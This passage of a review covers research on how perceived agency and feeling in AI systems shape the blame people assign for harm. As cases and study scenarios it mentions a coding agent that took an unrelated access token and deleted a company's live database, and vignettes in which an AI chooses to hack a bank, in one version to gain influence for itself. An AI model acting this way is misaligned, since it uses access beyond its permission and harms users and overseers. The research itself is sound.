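# Perceived Agency, Perceived Feeling and Blame for Harm Caused by AI

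## The two dimensions of perceived mind and where people place AI systems

Mind perception is an observer's judgement of what mental capacities another entity has, whether or not it has them. People make these judgements about each other, animals, companies and machines. Psychologists usually describe them along two dimensions: agency, the capacity to plan, decide and control oneself, and experience, the capacity to feel, for example pain, pleasure or fear. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, the agency and experience people perceive in it may change how much they blame the system and how much they blame the companies and people who built it. These perceptions may also affect whether people would restrict, retrain or shut down the system.

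People blame machines even when an institution is clearly responsible for them. In December 2020, Stanford's medical centre in California drew up a list for its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Only seven of its more than 1,300 residents (doctors in training) made the list, Michigan Public (2020) reported, and residents complained that it included senior faculty who had worked from home since March. About 100 residents and fellows protested at a media event the hospital had arranged. A director told them that the hospital's algorithm "clearly didn't work", according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020). The protesters directed some of their anger at the algorithm too. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), a psychological study that starts from the episode, records the chant "Algorithm sucks".

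Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm was a formula with rules written by people, based on age, job and public health guidance, according to Ross and Brodwin (2020) in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*. It did not use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from data. Karen Hao, who covered the story for MIT Technology Review, pointed out in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that no resident doctor took part when the hospital decided the rules, and that staff had no way to report errors afterwards. Stanford Medicine took "complete responsibility for the errors" in a statement that appears in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020). People therefore blamed a set of rules with essentially no mind, as well as the people who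 wrote it. Most psychological research on AI and blame starts from a theory that ties blame to perceived mind, so the Stanford case is a useful check on how widely that theory applies.

### How people compare minds

The two dimensions come from an online survey reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which analysed 2,399 completed questionnaires. Respondents compared 13 characters, two at a time: a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God, the respondent, and a robot called Kismet.

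Each questionnaire covered a single question. A respondent who had picked pain, for instance, went through all 78 possible pairs of characters and marked on a five-point scale which of the two was more capable of feeling it. Averaging over respondents gave each character a score on each of 18 capacities. The researchers then looked for capacities that rise and fall together across characters, using principal components analysis, a method that reduces many correlated measures to a few underlying ones. Two components, or dimensions, accounted for 97% of the variation. Gray and colleagues published the loadings, which measure how closely each capacity tracks each dimension, with 1 as a perfect match. The loadings for seven of the 18 capacities appear here.

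| Capacity | What respondents compared | Loading on experience | Loading on agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Feeling hungry | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Fear | Feeling afraid or fearful | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Pain | Feeling physical or emotional pain | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Consciousness | Having experiences and being aware of things | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Planning | Making plans and working toward a goal | 0.55 | 0.82 |
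| Morality | Telling right from wrong and trying to do right | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Self-control | Restraining desires, emotions or impulses | 0.18 | 0.97 |

Respondents read that Kismet belonged to a new class of "sociable" robots, which pick up social signals from sight and sound and respond with gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling. Despite this description, they attributed little feeling to it. According to the summary in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), they rated Kismet about level with the dead woman on experience, and between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl on agency.

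Researchers disagree about the number of dimensions. In the 2007 data, experience accounted for 88% of the variation and agency for only 8%, so a single dimension would be almost enough to describe the results. Later studies that covered more entities did find a single dimension, running from no mind to a highly developed one. Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, found three. In the first of Malle's studies, students rated 16 agents, including humans, animals, robots and organisations, on 28 capacities. One dimension, "affect", largely matched experience. The capacities grouped under agency were split between the other two. Some joined a dimension of moral and mental regulation, which covers having values, deliberating and choosing, while others joined a dimension of "reality interaction", which covers perceiving, remembering, knowing and communicating.

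For judgements about AI, this split matters more than the exact number of dimensions. People could accept that a chatbot remembers and communicates well while denying that it has values or makes choices. Values and choice seem closer to what blame requires, but a single agency score averages them with memory and communication. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes functional agency, which means getting things done, from a stronger agency that involves intention or responsibility. Research on AI still usually uses the two-dimensional scheme.

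### From perceived mind to blame and protection

Gray and colleagues also asked respondents which character in a pair would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Across the 13 characters, deserved punishment correlated much more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). Another question asked which character it would be more painful to harm, and those answers correlated much more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26).

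The researchers connected these results to an old distinction in moral philosophy between moral agents and moral patients. A moral agent can do right or wrong, and so can deserve blame. A moral patient can be wronged by others, and so has a claim to protection. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* (Lima, Zhunis and colleagues, 2021) describes society as having responsibilities towards moral patients. On this theory, perceiving agency in a being leads people to see it as a moral agent, and perceiving experience in it leads them to see it as a moral patient.

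The evidence for that mapping was suggestive but limited. Each correlation is based on 13 data points, only one of which represents a machine. The agency dimension already included the capacity to tell right from wrong, which accounts for part of its correlation with deserved punishment. The wish to save a character from destruction correlated with both dimensions, so perceived agency as well as perceived feeling may make people reluctant to delete an AI.

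In *Moral Typecasting*, Gray and Wegner (2009) reasoned that a moral event has two roles, someone who does the deed and someone who receives it, and that people who see a being in one role find it hard to see the same being in the other. In one of their seven studies, 69 people read that Sam pushes a tray of glasses off a table and that a shard cuts Roger's leg. The researchers varied whether each character was 5 or 25 years old. Readers held Sam less responsible when he was 5, and they thought Roger felt more pain when he was 5. Ordinary beliefs about children could explain that result, so other studies varied a person's moral role directly. Those studies also found that people see those who do good or evil as less vulnerable to having good or evil done to them.

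Typecasting seems to conflict with the 2007 survey, which found that agency and experience were independent dimensions. Gray and Wegner answered that one can rotate the two axes by 45 degrees without changing the data. The sum of the two scores then measures how much mind a being has overall, and the difference measures which moral role suits it. A robot with moderate agency and almost no experience fits the role of agent much better than that of patient.

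Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) based a general account of moral judgement on the pairing of agent and patient. They proposed that people who see a suffering patient tend also to see an agent responsible for the suffering. That would help to explain the Stanford protest, in which residents who had been wronged treated the algorithm as the wrongdoer.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that the more agency people see in a system, the more they will blame it for harm, and the more experience they see in it, the more they will want to protect it. Typecasting also implies that a system that seems able to suffer will draw less blame, because people are less likely to see a sufferer as a culprit. Joo instead expects such a system to draw more blame, arguing that a being must have some grasp of feelings to understand what its actions do to others. Experiments have since tested both views.

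News coverage can attribute both agency and feeling to a chatbot. In January 2026, governments around the world protested after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated sexualised images of women and children without consent (Chan, *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, 2026). Several large outlets ran headlines saying that Grok had "apologized". Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) objected that a user had simply asked the chatbot to produce an apology. An apology implies that a party did wrong and regrets it, a combination of agency and feeling that typecasting suggests people would resist.

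There are more systematic reasons to be cautious about typecasting. *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting* (2012) argues that a scheme of one agent and one patient is too narrow for either morality or moral psychology, and also questions the data. *The Agency of Harmful Agents* reports experiments in which people denied agency to those who do harm, whereas typecasting predicts that they would attribute more agency to them. In a replication plan, Xiao described the original studies as influential but underpowered (their samples were too small to give reliable results) and noted that nobody had yet repeated them. The prediction that perceived feeling lowers blame therefore has weaker support than the prediction that perceived agency raises it.

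### Blame, causation, liability and punishment

Blame is the judgement that a party is at fault for a harm. According to Joo, it draws on judgements about whether the party could have acted differently, foresaw the consequences and broke a norm on purpose. Causing a harm is different from being to blame for it. In April 2026 a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software for a user, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, recounts that the agent had a problem with its login credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume.

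People can agree that the agent's command caused the loss and still disagree about who is at fault. Research on blame usually separates the developer, which builds a system, from the deployer, which puts it into service, and the user, who gives it instructions. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic had built the underlying model, the maker of Cursor had built the agent around it, and PocketOS had set the agent to work. An observer might blame any of them, the agent, or several at once.

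Legal liability determines who must remedy a harm, and the party held liable may not be the one people blame. On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI* that the summaries had linked two publishers to scams, and that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. The court rejected Google's argument that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the sources. Someone who fully accepts the ruling may still feel that the AI was at fault.

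Punishment is different again because it concerns what a wrongdoer deserves to suffer, and it is an awkward fit for machines. Joo observes that an AI does not face the consequences that blame has for a person, and suggests that this makes AI a convenient target. Studies often switch between these terms, so a result about one may not hold for another. For example, the correlation of 0.82 in the 2007 survey concerned deserved punishment, whereas participants in Joo's first study divided up responsibility.

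Autonomy is how far a system is described as choosing its own goals and means. It is a property of the system or of the text that introduces it, while perceived agency is the observer's judgment. Many experiments increase autonomy in order to increase perceived agency, but this can fail. Ladak and colleagues told respondents that the Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner, cleans floors "autonomously" and without human help, but respondents still rated it among the systems with the least agency.

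### Ratings of actual AI systems

That result comes from the broadest comparison of real systems so far. Ladak and colleagues recruited a sample of US residents that matched the population on age, sex and ethnicity, and kept 975 after attention checks. The study covered 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. Each participant rated a random 13 of the 26 on scales from 0 to 100. Each entity came with a name, an image and a two-sentence description.

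The researchers measured each judgement with two questions. For agency, they asked how far the entity can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control. For experience, they asked about pain and pleasure. Moral agency combined how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person with how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. Moral patiency combined how wrong it would be to harm the entity with how much moral concern it deserves.

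| Judgement (mean, 0–100) | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Lowest of all 26 | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, 21.85 | Cicero, 39.42 | Rock, 4.01 | 93.72 |
| Experience | Roomba, 4.86 | Jennie, 16.87 | Plate, 3.64 | 96.93 |
| Moral agency | Roomba, 23.20 | Tesla Full Self-Driving car, 54.58 | Plate, 9.33 | 94.28 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba, 18.41 | Jennie, 35.92 | Rock, 11.74 | 95.39 |

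Jennie is a robotic puppy for companionship, and Cicero is a Meta program that negotiates and deceives in the board game Diplomacy. Respondents rated every AI as having more agency than the inanimate objects and less than an ant. The agency ratings of five AIs, including Cicero and the Tesla, did not differ significantly from that of a chicken, the animal they rated lowest. ChatGPT and the other two chatbots ranked in the middle of the AIs.

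The AIs scored at the bottom on experience. Respondents rated ChatGPT no more capable of feeling pain and pleasure than a rock or a hard drive. Even Jennie, which responds to touch with lifelike movements and sounds, scored far below an ant.

Ratings of moral agency were higher and varied more. The self-driving Tesla was rated similarly to a chimpanzee, but well below a corporation or an adult human. ChatGPT was rated similarly to a cat. Perceived agency does not explain this ordering. Cicero had the highest agency rating of the AI systems, but on moral agency it was above only the Roomba and AlphaZero, another game-playing program. The Tesla was rated highest of the AI systems on moral agency even though its description mentioned human supervision. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people respond to the harm a system could do, since a car can kill and a mental health chatbot can damage its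 users, while a program that plays board games can do little harm. They also suggest that when nobody can predict a system's exact decisions, and responsibility is therefore unclear, people may hold whatever is closest to the harm responsible. This second explanation would also fit the Stanford example.

The statistical models show the same pattern. Among the AIs, an agency rating 10 points higher went with a moral agency rating about 2.8 points higher, and an experience rating 10 points higher went with one about 2.6 points higher. Together, agency and experience accounted for only 11% of the variation in moral agency ratings, so other factors explain most of why people hold one AI more responsible than another.

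The positive relation between experience and moral agency is hard to reconcile with typecasting, which would predict a negative one. It also seems specific to AIs. In a model that included all 26 entities, experience was positively related to moral agency for AIs but unrelated to it for people, animals and objects. However, these are correlations, and some respondents may rate AIs highly on everything. The questions also didn't describe an actual accident, so they measure a general readiness to hold a system responsible rather than blame for a particular harm. Respondents may also have been thinking partly of a system's makers, although the researchers' additional analysis made this an unlikely explanation of the findings.

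In other studies, people attribute more experience to AI. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) describes findings at two extremes. In some, people see no more feeling in a language model than in a rock, and in others, a majority may see real mental states or even consciousness in AI. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most of a representative US sample attributed at least some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users attributed more.

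The two findings are compatible. If six people in ten gave ChatGPT 10 points out of 100 for feeling and the rest gave it none, a majority would see some feeling in it and the average would still be 6. Ladak and colleagues cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing three short prompts and its replies. Ratings based on a picture and two sentences may therefore understate how much agency and experience regular users perceive. They are also weak evidence of how people perceive newer agents that act on a user's computer, such as the one that deleted the PocketOS database. The most similar of the 14 systems was AgentGPT, an early program for carrying out multi-step tasks, which scored higher than ChatGPT on agency.

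### Why experience ratings near zero cause trouble

People rate AI low on experience, which limits what later experiments can detect. Joo asked 180 people to rate the agency and experience of AIs that had committed moral violations, on scales from 1 to 7. Agency averaged 2.54, about a quarter of the way up the scale, and experience averaged 1.57, less than a tenth of the way up.

Statisticians call this a floor effect. To test whether perceived feeling correlates with blame, a researcher needs some people who see a lot of feeling in an AI and some who see little. When nearly everyone answers at or just above the minimum, a few unusual respondents can produce a correlation or hide one. Typecasting also implies that people who blame a machine should come to see it as less able to feel, but if they already rated its feeling at the minimum, their ratings cannot fall.

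Experiments that try to raise perceived experience may also raise it too little to test whether it affects blame. Suppose a researcher describes an AI as emotional, and the average rating of its experience rises from 1.5 to 2.5 but blame does not change. Perceived feeling may have no effect on blame, or respondents may never have really believed the description, since a rating of 2.5 still means they saw very little feeling. Measuring perceived experience after the description helps distinguish these explanations, but it cannot make up for a description that barely worked.

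In Joo's data, people who saw more experience in an AI also tended to see more agency in it (a correlation of 0.50), so a stronger description that makes an AI seem emotional may also make it seem more deliberate. Any change in blame could then come from either perception. Some researchers avoid floor effects by telling respondents outright that an AI is sentient, meaning that it has good and bad feelings. This produces the necessary contrast, but respondents are then judging an imagined machine that most people do not think they have encountered.

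## How perceived agency leads people to blame the AI

People rate AI systems low on agency, but experimenters can shift these ratings by changing a few words in a description. The usual account of how this leads to blame begins with a cue that a machine acts for itself, such as the label "robot" or a choice that nobody asked it to make. In this account, the cue leads people to see more agency in the machine. It then becomes reasonable to ask what the machine intended, what it could foresee and whether it could have acted differently, and people blame it according to the answers. There is good evidence that the cues raise blame, but less about the steps in between, because most experiments measure only one or two of them.

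### The questions behind a judgement of blame

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) propose the path model, which describes the steps by which people come to blame one another. An observer first notices an event that breaks a norm and asks whether an agent caused it. If no agent did, as with a storm, the observer may feel angry or sad but has no one to blame. If an agent did, the observer asks whether the agent acted intentionally.

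If the act was intentional, the observer then considers the agent's reasons. Self-defence lowers blame, while a selfish or vengeful motive raises it. If the act was unintentional, the observer considers whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so, meaning that it could both foresee the event and physically stop it.

The same questions apply to the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Observers who think the agent deleted the data on purpose will ask why, and may decide that a login problem was a poor reason. Those who think it was a mistake will ask whether the agent should have checked first, and whether it could have known that the database was live. Those who regard the agent as a tool will instead ask about the people who set it to work.

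Perceived agency matters most when the observer decides whether an agent was involved at all. According to Malle and colleagues, a candidate for blame must not only move by itself but also be able to understand and remember norms and adjust its behaviour to them, which is why people do not blame infants. These abilities overlap heavily with the agency dimension, which includes self-control, planning and telling right from wrong. If a machine seems to lack them, people can still blame its owner. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, give the example of a pit bull that bites a child in a park. People blame the owner, who could and should have kept the dog on a leash.

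People who see more agency in a machine do not necessarily blame it more, since an agent that acts for reasons can have good ones. Describing a machine as making a choice leads people to see it as able to choose, but how much they blame it also depends on which choice they think it should have made. Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* used a dilemma in which four people die unless one person is sacrificed to save them. People blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for acting, while the reverse was true for a human.

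The model fits the Stanford protest less well, because residents blamed a formula that could not understand a norm. Joo's point that AI is a convenient target may help explain this. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* argues that communities demand evidence for blame because blame can harm the critic, the wrongdoer and the community, so people may feel they need less evidence to blame a formula.

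Malle and colleagues acknowledged that the studies behind the model had tested its parts separately but never the model as a whole. Much the same is true of research on AI.

### What a label does

In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) tested a very small cue, which was how the machine in an accident was described. They wrote two versions of short accounts of accidents in 24 settings, including surgery, cleaning and manufacturing. In one account, a worker at a car plant is repairing a conveyor belt when a sharp metal rod impales the worker's shoulder. One version said "an autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, and the other said "a fabrication machine" was. The two versions were otherwise identical, and neither included information about choices or internal states.

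Each of the 145 participants in Study 1 read eight accounts of accidents, four with a robot and four with a machine, and rated statements on scales from 1 to 7. Six statements measured perceived agency, for example that the robot or machine could exert self-control. Three measured blame: that it caused the accident, was morally responsible and was blameworthy. Participants also rated a human manager on these three statements.

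The label "autonomous robot" raised perceived agency by 0.27 points and blame by 0.29. In Study 2, which repeated the experiment with 143 people, the increases were 0.30 and 0.35. These shifts are small, about a twentieth of the scale's range, but only the label had changed. Participants in Study 2 also rated experience, giving scores near zero under both labels. Perceived feeling therefore cannot explain why they blamed robots more than machines. Because the scores were so low, though, the study does not rule out that perceived feeling matters in other cases.

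Dawtry and Callan then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect on blame ran through perceived agency. The analysis rests on two equations, shown here without their constants and error terms:

agency = a × label

blame = c′ × label + b × agency

The product a × b estimates the label's effect through agency, and c′ is the label's remaining effect when agency is held constant. The table gives the estimates with 95% confidence intervals. The Study 2 estimates also adjust for perceived experience, so they differ slightly from the simple increases above.

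| Estimate | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the label on agency (a) | 0.27 (0.16 to 0.37) | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.38) |
| Relation of agency to blame (b) | 0.57 (0.45 to 0.70) | 0.54 (0.36 to 0.71) |
| Total effect of the label on blame | 0.29 (0.13 to 0.43) | 0.34 (0.21 to 0.47) |
| Effect of the label with agency held constant (c′) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.28) | 0.17 (0.05 to 0.28) |

In both studies a × b is about 0.15, roughly half of the total effect in Study 1 and a little less than half in Study 2. The data don't show what accounts for the rest, but in Study 2 it was clearly above zero, so the word "robot" probably also raises blame in some other way.

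In Study 1, the label made almost no difference to how much participants blamed the manager (estimated difference 0.03 points, interval −0.08 to 0.15). The path model would predict this, because the text described the manager as directly responsible for employees' health and safety whichever machine was involved. Participants did not rate developers, so the result does not extend to them.

### Why mediation does not prove cause

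Dawtry and Callan assigned the labels at random, so they can say that the label caused the differences in perceived agency and in blame. They could not assign participants a level of perceived agency, so the experiment does not establish that perceiving more agency leads people to blame the machine more. The estimate of b shows only that people who saw more agency in a machine also tended to blame it more, and there are several possible reasons for that.

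Participants may instead have felt first that the robot was at fault and then rated its agency higher to justify the feeling. An analysis with blame as the middle step could fit the same ratings. Malle and colleagues divide theories of moral judgement into "blame-late" theories, including their own, and "blame-early" theories. In the first kind, people work out an agent's mental states before blaming it, while in the second they blame it first and find the mental states afterwards. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman's reply to the path model, suggests that people may go back and forth, with blame and judgements about mental states influencing each other.

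Dawtry and Callan did not test whether blaming a machine leads people to see agency in it. They thought this unlikely because earlier research shows that perceived mental states affect blame, and because people would have no reason to blame a robot more than a machine for the same harm unless it first seemed to have some quality that deserved blame. The second argument is reasonable, but that quality need not be agency. The word "robot" might also suggest danger or unreliability, and either could raise ratings of both agency and blame. The agency and blame questions also overlapped. Someone who agreed with the agency statement that the machine could influence the outcome of situations would be likely to agree with the blame statement that it had caused the accident.

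Study 3 addressed the problem of order by having participants rate a robot's agency before they knew of any harm. The 282 participants first read about ABTAC, an armed humanoid military robot. Half read about a more sophisticated version, with better sensors, better recognition of people and objects, and different navigation, target tracking and human oversight. After rating its agency, all participants read that a commanding officer had ordered an operator to deploy the robot in a raid, that it had fired its machine gun in unclear circumstances, and that the team had found two dead men and an injured civilian girl, who later died.

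| Mean rating (1–7) | Less sophisticated robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's agency | 3.15 | 4.24 |
| Blame for the robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Blame for the officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Blame for the operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

Participants rated agency before they read about the girl's death, so blame for her death cannot have affected those ratings. They also blamed the more sophisticated robot more, while the small difference in blame for the operator was well within chance. This is better evidence than the mediation analysis that perceived agency comes before blame, but it does not isolate the effect of perceived agency. A robot that recognises people better is better equipped to avoid shooting a child, so participants could have blamed it more for failing at something it was built to do, without seeing any more of a mind in it. Agency ratings rose by a full point but blame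 rose by only about half a point, and participants blamed even the more sophisticated robot much less than either human.

### What changes when the AI chooses the means

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) explicitly described an AI making a choice, rather than only hinting at one with a label. In their Study 1, a user named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI works out for itself that hacking bank accounts is the best way, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Fifty participants rated the AI and Brown on separate scales from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not require blaming the other less. The average blame rating was 78 for the AI and 45 for Brown.

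When participants explained their ratings in their own words, about 26% of the responses referred to intent or foresight, 20% to autonomy and 18% to a broken norm. The path model describes these kinds of considerations.

Study 2 varied how much the AI decided. In the low-autonomy version, Brown tells the AI to make money by infiltrating the bank's accounts, so he sets both the goal and the means. The medium version repeats the events of Study 1, where he sets the goal and the AI chooses the means. In the high version, the AI chooses both. Brown tells it only about his political ambitions and his wish to raise campaign money, and the AI concludes that money would increase its own influence. Between 52 and 56 people read each version.

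| Mean rating (0–100) | User sets goal and means | AI chooses the means | AI chooses goal and means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame: AI | 47.1 | 73.8 | 73.2 |
| Blame: user | 87.2 | 49.7 | 49.4 |
| Causing the loss: AI | 61.8 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
| Causing the loss: user | 82.4 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
| Foresight: AI | 51.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Foresight: user | 81.5 | 42.4 | 41.3 |

When the AI chose the means, blame for the AI rose by about 27 points and blame for the user fell by more than 37. The path model accounts for both changes. A user who orders a bank hack intends it and has no good excuse. If he asks only for money, he does not intend a crime, so observers judge whether he should and could have prevented it. Participants rated his foresight in that case about half as high as when he ordered the hack. The AI, in turn, is now choosing a crime itself instead of carrying out someone else's plan.

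Part of the change in the blame placed on the user, Brown, comes from what he did and how the text described him. Only the low-autonomy version called him "malicious". Even without that word, someone who orders a theft is more culpable than someone who makes a vague request, however much agency readers see in the AI. The rise in the AI's blame is better evidence about the effect of autonomy, because the AI broke into the same bank in all three versions.

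The foresight ratings are harder to explain. Participants rated the AI's foresight 17 points higher when the hack was its own idea, although an AI that finds the bank's security flaws and moves the money is just as well placed to foresee the losses when someone orders it to. Participants may have assumed that a machine following orders does not think about consequences. Or they may have blamed the AI first and attributed foresight to it afterwards, as blame-early theories suggest. The study cannot distinguish these explanations.

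None of the ratings changed significantly between the medium version and the high version, in which the AI had its own goal, even though an AI that seeks power for itself is far more autonomous than one that interprets a request badly. Knowing that the AI had chosen to commit a crime may have been enough for participants to blame it. In the path model, the AI's motive could still matter, but neither helping a user make money nor seeking influence does much to justify robbing a bank. Participants still gave the user, Brown, a rating of 49 out of 100 in the high version, although he had asked the AI for nothing.

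### The same act by a human and by an AI

These results might suggest that people judge an AI that chooses for itself much as they would judge a person. Carro and Lagnado tested this in Study 3 by swapping the roles, so that the AI tells Brown either to make money by hacking the bank or simply to make money, and Brown does the hacking. They compared the answers of 160 new participants with those from Study 2.

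| What the party did | Blame when a human did it | Blame when an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the bank on those orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the bank after that request | 94 | 74 |

Participants blamed the human more than the AI for every act. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see humans as freer to depart from an instruction. A person who robs a bank on orders could have refused, and so seems to share the intention, whereas an AI may seem to have had little choice. Consistent with this explanation, the gap in blame between human and AI for the hacking itself was 40 points when the hacker was following orders and 20 when the hacker chose the crime.

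Freedom cannot fully explain the difference in blame, because the AI also received less blame when it gave the orders and no one was constraining it. The comparison is also weakened because the two groups of participants took part in separate studies and differed in average age by about seven years. In addition, one of the swapped stories called the AI "rogue", and readers may have found it strange that an AI wanted money for its own political campaign.

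In Study 5, participants read that the AI had two parts, a language model that interprets the user's request and plans the steps, and an "agentic tool" that carries them out. When the user ordered the hack, participants blamed the two parts about equally (48 for the model and 50 for the tool) and the user much more (93). When the AI chose the means, they blamed the tool more than the model (79 versus 70), a difference that was statistically significant but not large.

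A simple account based on agency does not easily explain this result. Planning is central to the agency dimension, and the language model did the planning, yet participants put more blame on the tool that carried out the plan. They may have blamed whatever was closest to the harm, a tendency that Carro and Lagnado note in earlier research on chains of human actors. The wording may also have contributed, because the text said the tool acted "autonomously" when it took users' credentials and moved the money.

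The user, Brown, also received less blame when the AI was divided. His rating was 28 in this study when the AI chose the means, compared with 50 in Study 2. The new text left out his explanation that he wanted money for a campaign, but this probably explains little of the drop, since Study 1 also left it out and he received 45 there. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility across all the parties a story names, even when they rate each party on a separate scale. In their remaining study, which added the AI's developer to the story, participants blamed the developer heavily too.

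### Whether people attribute guilty states of mind to robots

These experiments assume that people are willing to think of a machine as knowing and wanting things. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) tested whether people attribute *mens rea*, or guilty mind, to robots. This is the criminal law term for the state of mind that makes someone culpable. The 513 participants, all in the United States, read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was either an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not. The story ended either with a dry season, in which many people fell seriously ill, or with a rainy one, in which nobody did.

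Overall, participants attributed knowledge, and a desire to pollute, to the robot about as much as to the employee and the company, and judged its action about equally wrong. After allowing for the other factors, what Jarvis knew accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame, and the type of agent (robot, employee or company) accounted for about 4%.

The participants might have been speaking loosely, as people do when they say that a thermostat "knows" the temperature. To test this, Stuart and Kneer asked participants to rate, on one page, how far they agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" about it (in quotation marks), had information about it, or was aware of it. If participants had meant the robot's knowledge only figuratively, they should have preferred the more cautious wordings for the robot, but they did not.

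This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the story said outright that Jarvis knew, and participants who agreed may only have been repeating what they had read. Participants also did not have to choose between the four phrases, so someone who thought the robot knew only in a technical sense could agree with all of them. The result does show that people do not object when a text says a robot knows something, and that they then use that knowledge in judging the robot.

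Despite equal knowledge, participants did not blame the robot quite as much as the employee or the company when people fell ill. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, whereas humans usually get more blame for a worse outcome. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. Their preferred explanation is that once someone has been hurt, people look for a human who is really responsible and are reluctant to let a robot take the blame. However, participants rated only Jarvis, so the study does not show whether they blamed anyone else instead. The effect was also weak, barely reaching statistical significance when the robot knew about the pollution and not reaching it when the robot did not know.

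The knowledge ratings showed a similar pattern. When the robot knowingly polluted the water and people fell ill, participants were less willing to agree that the robot had known than that the human had, although both stories stated the knowledge in the same words. This difference did not appear when nobody was hurt. It was again small, but the weather should have no bearing on what Jarvis knew when spreading the fertiliser. The result suggests that people sometimes adjust their view of a robot's mind to fit the blame they want to assign, which is another reason not to assume that perceived agency always comes before blame.

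Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, examined what people do with such mental states once they have attributed them. They recruited people in the UK and analysed 625 responses. Each participant read about Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines with high or low agency and high or low experience. Participants then rated how wrong, harmful and intentional her actions were in nine situations, such as a driving accident and biased university admissions. The researchers modelled wrongness as follows, leaving out differences between individuals:

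wrongness = B₁ × harm + B₂ × intention + B₃ × harm × intention

People gave more weight to intention, and less to harm, when judging humans than when judging machines. In the model of how wrong an action was judged to be, the coefficients for humans were 0.204 for harm (B₁), 0.372 for intention (B₂) and 0.226 for the interaction between the two (B₃). For machines they were 0.334, 0.216 and 0.158. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and harm at 0.5, going from a wholly unintentional act to a wholly intentional one raises the judged wrongness of a human's action by about 0.49 and of a machine's by about 0.30.

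Judgements of a machine moved towards the human pattern when it seemed to have more agency, but not when it seemed to have more experience. Perceived agency may therefore add to blame and may also make people treat a machine's intentions as relevant at all, as one would expect from the path model. However, the study measured how wrong people thought an action was, and a person can think an action wrong without blaming whoever did it. Malle and colleagues treat these as separate judgements because wrongness concerns the act and blame concerns the agent.

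### Described autonomy and perceived agency

Carro and Lagnado use "agency" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, since autonomy was the only aspect of agency they changed. They varied what the AI did in the story but did not ask participants how much agency or control they saw in it, so the lack of difference in blame between the medium and high versions is ambiguous. Extra perceived agency may add no blame once an AI has chosen to commit a crime. Alternatively, participants may not have seen any more agency in an AI with its own goals, just as people saw little in a Roomba that cleans "autonomously". Dawtry and Callan measured perceived agency, which makes their results easier to interpret even though the effects were smaller.

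The cases are also invented, and most of the stories state as fact what people argue about after a real incident. Carro and Lagnado's medium version states that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" to hack the bank. After an actual failure, the company may call the same behaviour a malfunction, the user may call it a decision, and an outsider may have no way to tell which it was. Experiments of this kind measure how much people blame an AI once they accept that it made a choice, but not how readily they accept that it did.

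The label studies come closer to that situation, because participants learned nothing about what the machine had decided. Blame rose in them by about a twentieth of the scale, compared with more than a quarter when participants read that the AI chose to commit the crime. The label studies also covered 24 kinds of accident, whereas Carro and Lagnado used variations on one bank robbery and Stuart and Kneer used one polluted water supply. All of these participants answered online about strangers and had nothing at stake. A customer who had lost their savings might care less about whether the AI had chosen the means and more about who could return the money.

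## Whether perceived feeling raises or lowers blame

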